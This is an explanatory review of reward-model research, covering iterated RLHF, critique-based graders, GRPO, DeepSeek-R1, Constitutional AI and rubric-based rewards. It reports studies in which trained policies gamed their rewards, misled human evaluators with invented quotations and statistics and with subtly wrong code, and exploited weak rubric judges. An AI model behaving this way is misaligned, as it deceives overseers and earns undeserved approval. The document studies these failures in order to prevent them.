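A developer can also keep collecting judgements of the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. Christiano and colleagues had already shown why this matters in their Pong experiment.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

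*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

With α = 1 and β = 0.25 again, a single round peaks at a distance of about 20, where the gain is 5. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 5 would gain about 12 in total. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared new answers for 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, though for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every version.

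Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safer, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. But restarting gives up the progress of earlier rounds. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models even fewer, so the exact pattern may not apply to large models.

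### Expert feedback on stories and research plans

Fresh judgements are hardest to get when only a few experts can make them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to get more from each judgement by using written criticism. They tested this on two open-ended tasks. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment.

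The "expert" was a stronger language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, each writing a detailed critique followed by a score out of 100. A grader that took less compute to run, based on the same model as the policy, supplied the reward during training.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these results as the maximum and measured other methods by the share of the gap they recovered:

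(score reached − starting score)/(maximum score − starting score).

Recovering 80 percent of the gap for stories therefore means an improvement of about 31 points.

To measure the effect of early stopping alone, they next trained against the unaided grader and used the expert only to decide when to stop, checking every 50 to 100 steps. This recovered 8 percent of the gap for stories and 39 percent for plans.

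They then used the expert's feedback to improve the grader, in two ways. In the cheaper method, the grader's parameters stayed fixed and only its instructions changed:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert criticises and scores some of them.
2. A strong language model turns ten of these examples into a rubric for the grader, and repeats this to produce 10 or 20 candidate rubrics.
3. The researchers keep the three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's on other outputs.
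4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the average of the resulting scores.
5. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has dropped significantly, the process returns to the first step. Otherwise training continues.

For stories, this recovered up to 35 percent of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, but nearly all the improvement came before the second update. For plans, it did no better than the unaided grader with early stopping.

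The other method changed the grader's parameters. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, starting with a large batch about the original policy's outputs. Every few hundred steps, they collected critiques of the policy's latest outputs, trained the grader on those, and continued from the current policy. This worked much better:

| Source of the reward | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
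|---|---|---|
| Unaided grader, stopped early | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with updated rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader trained on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader trained on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores. Even the smallest training version began with 3,000 critiques. If a human expert needed 15 minutes for each, that first batch alone would take 750 hours.

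For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many judgements as in the largest version. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against the grader within 200 steps and the agreement disappeared again.

This is probably because a score of 62 doesn't show whether the story had a clumsy plot or too many clichés. A grader that learns only from scores can match them using any feature that happens to go with good stories in its data, and that feature may stop predicting quality once the policy changes. A critique identifies the faults, which the grader can then check for in unfamiliar stories. In another test, a grader that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores, which also suggests that the critiques contained most of the useful information.

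The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the feedback, because the grader trained only on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring. Writing a critique may itself make a grader more robust. Ye and Benton didn't test the two kinds of feedback on research plans, and they ran each method only once or twice.

In the Atari experiments, new policies exploited reward models that Ibarz and colleagues had stopped updating. Ye and Benton also trained new story-writing policies from scratch against finished graders. A grader that had learned only from the original policy's stories didn't recover the full gap, but graders from the second and third rounds did. A fixed reward can apparently work if its training data include the kinds of output that appear later in training.

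### Answers that convince without being right

All the experiments with gold models and stand-in experts treat the final judge as right by definition, so a policy can fool the proxy but not the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) removed this simplification in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's answers to tasks whose correct answers were known.

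In one task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering policy, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

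Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. In all three cases they approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The table also shows how often they accepted a wrong output:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
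|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about 58.5 percent of the trained policy's answers, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between the two options.

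On programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote a few more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the original policy's passed 58.3 percent, yet only the original's failed the evaluator's checks. On questions, the original policy sometimes contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, while the trained policy argued consistently and backed its claims with invented quotations and statistics.

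The policies could learn this without any intention to deceive, because training rewarded whatever looked right, and for hard questions it was apparently easier to improve an answer's appearance than the answer itself. The policies had only 7 billion parameters, evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, and the programming reward was unusually crude. But developers do use reward models like the Chatbot Arena one, and the effect was about as large with it as with the task-specific reward model.

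### Why fresh judgements don't fix this

Suppose a correct but cautious answer deserves a score of 1 and a wrong answer with invented statistics deserves 0, but evaluators in a hurry would give the first 0.8 and the second 1. An early reward model that has seen few answers of this kind might give the wrong answer a score of 2. New judgements would lower that score to 1, and the reward model would then match its evaluators perfectly, but it would still score the wrong answer higher than the correct one.

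Fresh judgements correct the reward model where it differs from the evaluators, but not where the evaluators themselves are wrong, because the new judgements contain the same error as the old ones. Additional rounds may even make this error worse, since they let training continue for longer without any visible decline. Ensembles have the same limitation, because all their members learn from the same people. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their experiments.

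Better judgements would help where more judgements of the same quality would not. Evaluators might have more time, look up sources, or use assistants of the kind Leike and colleagues proposed. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on whether the outputs were actually correct, instead of on a stand-in for human approval. Those policies' outputs were correct more often, and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less often.

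## Answer checkers, written criteria and model judges, 2024–2026

Wen and colleagues could reward correctness directly because their questions had known answers and their programming problems came with tests. Mathematics and programming have many such tasks, and from 2024 developers increasingly trained language models on them using a program that checks the answer instead of a reward model. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Like a game result, an answer check takes little compute and doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. This holds only if the check is thorough, and the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment were not.

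### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and did not first teach it to imitate good answers. For each mathematics problem, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the policy's code on a set of tests. The policy earned a second reward, with equal weight, for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

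Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The total was about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then solved 77.9 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition on its first attempt, up from 15.6 percent before training. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although training did not directly reward either.

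Guo and colleagues say they did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. They add that retraining the reward model, the usual remedy, takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's writing showed the checker's limits. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance on the problems, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text.

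The researchers still used reward models for general requests, though an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. It judged each pair of answers four times, with the order varied at random. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score and kept the preferred and rejected answers about the same length overall. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking.

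The final stage greatly improved the model's results on tests of general helpfulness. Its win rate rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 percent on ArenaHard, while its score in the mathematics competition rose by less than two points. But model judges grade both general tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they leave large-scale training on such tasks as an open problem.

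### Scoring an answer against its group

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. GRPO does without PPO's value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected score. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage is

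*A* = (*r* − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in PPO, it limits how much one update can change the policy.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Unusual results produce larger adjustments, as they do in Elo ratings.

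Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also makes any pointless detour in it more likely, just as the winner's poor moves in a Go game get the same reward as the good ones. This is one reason to generate many answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with earlier methods.

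GRPO also suits learned reward models. A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores that include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean score of the answers sampled for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers to each question, and raised accuracy on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. GRPO therefore does not require an answer checker, though DeepSeek combined the two in R1.

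When the reward comes from a noisy judge, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small random differences in score. If a judge gives seven answers 7 out of 10 and happens to give the eighth 8, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Some later versions of GRPO leave out the division.

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work out how often this happens with a right-or-wrong reward. If each of *G* answers is correct with probability *p*, the chance of a uniform group is

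*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails is 43 percent in a group of eight and about 19 percent in a group of 16. A reward that gives partial credit can still separate a near miss from an attempt that is far off.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested this on a model that rewrites search queries. Rewards differed within 6.5 percent of groups when they were yes or no, compared with 44 percent when they were graded. The paper's argument is mainly about hard prompts, but it reports that every rewrite failed in about 18 percent of groups. In most of the groups with identical yes-or-no rewards, then, every rewrite probably succeeded. Partial credit can help there too, by distinguishing an adequate answer from a very good one.

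### Constitutional AI

GRPO can use any reward that gives each answer a number. To train on open-ended tasks in the same way, developers needed a new source for that number. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these tasks make up 56.4 percent of what people use language models for.

One possible source of judgements is a language model that applies written standards. Anthropic had used this idea in 2022, in *Constitutional AI*, to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model first answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers. A preference model was then trained on these choices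 instead of human judgements of harmlessness, and it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to make the standards behind an assistant's behaviour easier to see. It also wanted the new assistant to explain its objections, since its earlier one often gave evasive refusals. The method also saved time, because changing the objective no longer meant collecting new comparisons.

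The principles were general. They could require an answer to avoid causing harm, but not specify what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), places *Constitutional AI* at the start of a move from overall verdicts to explicit criteria. The survey defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are written in plain language, clearly structured, independent of one another, and able to be checked separately by different judges. In the finest-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

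### Rubrics as Rewards

Researchers were already using rubrics to grade finished models before 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the reward during training, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the imbalance too quickly can cause harm. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Other criteria cover the working and the patient's data. A program that searched for "150" could check the dose, but not whether the answer explained why it was partial.

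If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

An answer checker is the special case with one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

Suppose someone asks about a headache that won't go away. The rubric has three good features, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a fault with a weight of −4. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively in their experiments, so avoiding the fault earns 4 points and the maximum is 14:

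| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks which medicines the person takes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not recommend an unsafe dose | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **11** | **10** |

Answer A gets a reward of 11/14, or 0.79, and answer B gets 10/14, or 0.71. If the fault had kept its weight of −4, the weights would add up to 6 and the rewards would be 7/6 and 6/6. Both versions produce identical advantages in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

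The weights matter more than this choice. An answer that omits the urgent signs but gets everything else right scores 9/14, lower than answer B, which gives an unsafe dose. Few doctors would agree with that order. A larger penalty would correct it, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of applying a rubric. In the explicit version, a model judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. Language models wrote the rubrics, and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge.

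The implicit version did best overall. Compared with asking the judge for a grade without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The science result is more independent of the training method, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics and a model judge. Writing a rubric for each prompt worked better than using the same general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every prompt.

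A second experiment, which used HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the improvement came from:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
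| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a good reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Grading with a rubric written without the reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than grading against the answer itself. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than grading against a reference answer, but this difference is too small to support that.

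They also removed parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 percent. Removing the listed faults made no difference, and the researchers suspect this is because models are poor at predicting which faults a policy will commit. Removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. At least in this experiment, covering more aspects of a good answer mattered more than weighting them.

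### Who writes the rubric

Comparing human-written and model-written rubrics suggests that experts don't have to write the criteria themselves. HealthBench's criteria, about 48,000 in total, took a great deal of doctors' time. But the model-written rubrics that matched human-written ones depended on good reference answers, so they still drew on outside expertise. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained policy scored 32.4 percent instead of 35.9. Policies trained on rubrics that other models wrote without references scored between 31.1 and 34.2 percent, and larger models wrote only slightly better rubrics than small ones.

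Bansal and colleagues used experts more sparingly. Specialists graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, mainly in terms of four qualities, such as whether the new query kept the original meaning. The researchers turned these qualities into weighted criteria for a model judge, and checked that its scores agreed with the experts' before using it for training. They combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. Training on the combined score improved two measures of search quality by up to 6 and 6.7 percent over yes-or-no rewards. However, the training questions came from a public dataset and the automatic measure used its known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work where nobody knows the answer.

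A third option is to learn the rubric from preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present Rubric-ARM, which consists of two language models with 8 billion parameters each. The generator reads a prompt and writes a rubric. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, then picks the better answer. Both models first learn from examples, and then take turns at training:

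1. The generator stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge earns a reward when it picks the answer that the dataset marks as preferred.
2. The judge stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because a generator that is still trying out very different rubrics makes training unstable. A rubric counts as good if it helps the judge predict preferences, so nobody has to specify what a good rubric looks like. Across nine reward-model tests, Rubric-ARM scored 4.7 percent higher on average than the systems it was compared with.

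Judging a rubric by how well it predicts evaluators' choices can also build their biases into it. If evaluators chose longer answers for their length, a criterion such as "covers the subject in depth" would predict their choices well, and the generator would learn to write it. Experts writing a rubric from their own knowledge might leave that criterion out. But a learned rubric puts the bias into words, so a developer who reads it can remove the criterion, which they couldn't do with an ordinary reward model's single score.

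Some criteria don't need a model judge. In the Huawei paper *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy that instead. A model judge scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. It doesn't see the image, so it can't fill in details that the response left out.

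Yu and colleagues also changed how the scores combine, giving a reward of 0 to any response that fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the others. If avoiding an unsafe dose were essential in the headache example, answer B would score 0 instead of 10/14. With three sets of training data, their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, against 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for an answer checker alone. The gains are small but consistent, and come from tasks where a checker already works fairly well.

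### Grades or contests

Even with a rubric, both models and people have difficulty assigning absolute grades, such as deciding whether a story deserves a 7 or an 8. Several groups have therefore gone back to comparisons, using a model as the evaluator and applying the results directly in GRPO.

In the simplest version, the judge compares every answer in a group with every other, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. This is the Borda count again, with the policy's own answers as the candidates. An answer that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 0.71. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so researchers usually run each comparison in both orders. Comparing all the pairs in a group of 16 this way takes 240 judgements, while grading each answer individually takes 16. Picking one answer at random and comparing the other 15 with it, again in both orders, takes 30.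 Writing-Zero, a 2025 system for training creative writing, used a reference answer from within the group in this way.

The average share of wins in a group is always one half, so this reward separates better answers from worse ones but can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament Style RL* uses fixed opponents. Before training, the researchers collect and rank a small set of reference answers of varying quality. Each new answer competes against all the references, and its reward is the share it beats. The rewards can rise as the policy improves, and an occasional mistake by the judge has little effect. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two different models, and blind comparisons by people also favoured it. One likely limit is that a policy that beats every reference gets the same reward for all its answers, which gives GRPO no learning signal.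 Contests within a group don't have this problem, since the opponents improve along with the policy.

Motwani and colleagues combined contests between answers with rubrics. The judge, a frozen copy of the policy's 4-billion-parameter starting model, compared answers on one criterion at a time. Training began with a single criterion, and the researchers added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. The researchers expected this changing target to be harder to exploit than a fixed rubric.

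The method assumes that judging is easier than doing, and Motwani and colleagues tested this for short fiction. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. The reference judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, judged the chosen story better than a single attempt more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. This supports the assumption, which Leike and colleagues had made in 2018, at least when a stronger model's judgement is the standard.

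After training, people preferred the policy's stories to those of the starting model 70.5 percent of the time. On a benchmark where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the policy beat the starting model 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for a policy trained on graded rubric scores. On another writing benchmark, which gives each model a score, the two trained policies were nearly equal, at 80.9 and 80.3, while the starting model scored 77.0. Pairwise training may have done better on the first benchmark partly because that benchmark also compares stories in pairs. The method combined pairwise contests with gradually added criteria, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

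In *RLLM*, a paper from Meta, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a judge with 32 billion parameters to reason about answers before scoring them, then used its scores to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They found that the judge had to be considerably more capable than the policy, whereas Motwani and colleagues got good results from a judge no stronger than the original policy. The tasks may explain the difference, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics problems, and a judge that can't solve such a problem may not recognise a wrong solution.

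The policy that Whitehouse and colleagues trained with a model judge won 14.7 percent of contests on a creative writing test, compared with 8.5 percent for a policy trained with a conventional reward model. On the general test AlpacaEval, the figures were much closer, at 49.2 and 47.2 percent. The conventional reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so size may account for some of the advantage. The judge also helped with mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check, for instance because two correct formulas can look different. Training on such problems with a rule-based checker gave an average accuracy of 35.7 percent on five mathematics tests, while training with the judge gave 43.2 percent.

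### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

Wang and colleagues also wanted to combine human feedback with the precision of a checker. Their reward models can score an answer against a principle that the user supplies. In their view, human preferences cover nearly every quality but usually come without explicit criteria, which makes them hard to interpret and easier to exploit. Checkers can only judge correctness.

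Wang and colleagues trained reward models on yes-or-no verdicts, such as "accuracy of information: yes" and "code readability: no". Unlike comparisons, these verdicts record what was good or bad about an answer. With the same amount of data, the reward models did better than Bradley–Terry models. The team then used one to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, which matched or exceeded DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on three general tests and cost less than 5 percent as much to run. These tests measure how well an assistant answers ordinary requests, and model judges grade them, so the result doesn't mean the model was as good at hard mathematics.

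The main difference from Rubrics as Rewards is that Wang and colleagues' principles come from people's reactions to actual answers, whereas a rubric for a particular prompt describes what a good answer should contain before anyone has seen the policy's attempts. The principles can therefore cover faults that nobody would have predicted. But a principle such as clarity applies to almost any answer, and a judge can't learn from it that the first dose of bicarbonate should be about 150 milliequivalents.

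### Testing a reward model

Before training a policy, developers usually test a reward model on answers whose order they already know, and count how often it scores the better answer higher. The tests differ in what they make difficult:

| Test | What the reward model must do | Success rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Detect small errors when answers also differ in length and formatting | 50% |
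| JudgeBench | Tell correct from incorrect answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | In most sections, find the one good answer among four | 25% |

Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 81.4 percent on JudgeBench, the highest score on the leaderboard on 24 September 2025. It still rated the wrong answer higher in nearly one in five of the benchmark's hard pairs.

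An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee good training. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that reward models with almost equal accuracy could disagree about which of 16 summaries was best. Yu and colleagues explain that a judge's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because the policy can earn rewards from any mistake that follows a pattern. When the judge scores a fixed set of answers, its mistakes only make the results less accurate.

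Their own judge was right about 95 percent of individual criteria. Suppose another judge with the same accuracy made all its mistakes on responses that sounded confident and gave no reasons. Such responses might make up only 5 percent of the test, but a policy could learn to write nothing else, and the judge would then be wrong nearly all the time. A judge with the same test score whose mistakes were scattered at random would remain useful, because the policy would have no pattern to learn.

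The choice of test answers matters too. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on answers from the policy it would later supervise. This worked better than training it on other models' answers or prompting a much larger model with 120 billion parameters. A general test can't measure this advantage, because its answers come from other models. In GRPO, the judge must also distinguish between a group of answers from the same policy, which are often similar in quality. Bansal and colleagues showed that an accurate reward can still give most groups no useful signal if it scores all the answers in a group the same.

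Test accuracy is therefore better for rejecting poor reward models than for choosing between good ones. To make that choice, a developer would have to train a policy with each reward model and have a trusted judge compare the results, which takes far more work than running a benchmark.

### What people still contribute

Research teams at companies such as Huawei and Vanguard combined automatic checks, rubrics and model judges in 2026. Their papers describe experiments on particular tasks, not the training of a widely used assistant, so they are limited evidence about commercial practice.

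In most of this work, people no longer judge answers during training, but the research still depends on human judgement in other ways. Rubrics as Rewards used reference answers, some written by experts, and doctors' criteria in the final test. Wang and colleagues needed people's written comments, and Bansal and colleagues needed specialists to explain their grades. Guo and colleagues relied on people to help create example answers for tasks such as writing, where they had no dependable reward.

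Motwani and colleagues relied on human judgement in several ways, though they describe their method as needing no human annotation. Somebody had to choose the criteria and the order in which to introduce them. The frozen judge's developer had already trained it, probably partly on human preferences. People also compared the finished stories, and without that check all the evidence of improvement would have come from other language models.

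Yu and colleagues replaced more of the human work with models. Several leading models proposed criteria for each question, and the proposals were then merged into a rubric. To train the judge, they had several models score each response and used the middle score as the correct one. This removes a mistake that only one model makes, but a mistake that most of the models share would remain in the judge's training data and could also have shaped the rubric that the judge applies.

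## How models exploit written criteria

A policy trained on a rubric can earn points it doesn't deserve in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The rubric has three criteria:

1. Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and explains why.
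2. Suggests paracetamol as an alternative.
3. Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist.

A vague answer might read, "Be careful, because ibuprofen can interact with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually a better choice, but check with your pharmacist." This answer doesn't mention bleeding, so it meets only two of the three criteria. A careless judge may still credit all three because the warning is about the right subject.

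A dangerous answer might explain the bleeding risk properly, suggest paracetamol and recommend a pharmacist, then add that the patient could skip the warfarin whenever the knee is bad. That advice could lead to a stroke, but the answer meets all three criteria, so even a perfect judge would have to give it full marks. Only a better rubric would correct this score, whereas a better judge would be enough for the vague answer.

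### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric, which a model judge applied.

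They trained the policy twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in Rubrics as Rewards. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the original policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

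With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To find out how many of the new points were undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps and listed the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

(weight of new credits that all three panel models reject)/(weight of all new credits).

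If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel of three models rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A credit that only two models reject does not count, so the measure is deliberately conservative.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

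By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new points were for things the panel agreed it had not done. Using a bigger policy did not help. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rise in the share of wrong credits during training is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself, because judges also make errors when grading the original policy. In medicine, the panel gave that policy about a quarter of the available marks. The weak judge wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected about 7 percent. Out of 100 criteria, it would credit about 28, and 10 of those credits, or 36 percent, would be wrong before any training. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger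 judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but in medicine the strong judge's steady 15 to 21 percent may be little more than its ordinary error rate.

An outside test supports the finding about the weak judge. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the medical policies against the doctors' criteria in HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 percent to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9 percent and finished at 31.6.

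### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each one without mentioning its subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted only some of them. An answer might warn about bleeding but not explain the cause.
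- In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer had not said. An answer might recommend paracetamol, and the judge might assume that it had also warned against ibuprofen.
- In 29 percent, the judge matched the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting "can interact with warfarin" as a warning about bleeding.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers infer that these are general weaknesses in checking rubrics rather than quirks of one model. The most common error, giving credit when only one of two joint requirements was met, accounted for a third of cases. Rubric writers could probably prevent many of these errors by splitting such criteria in two.

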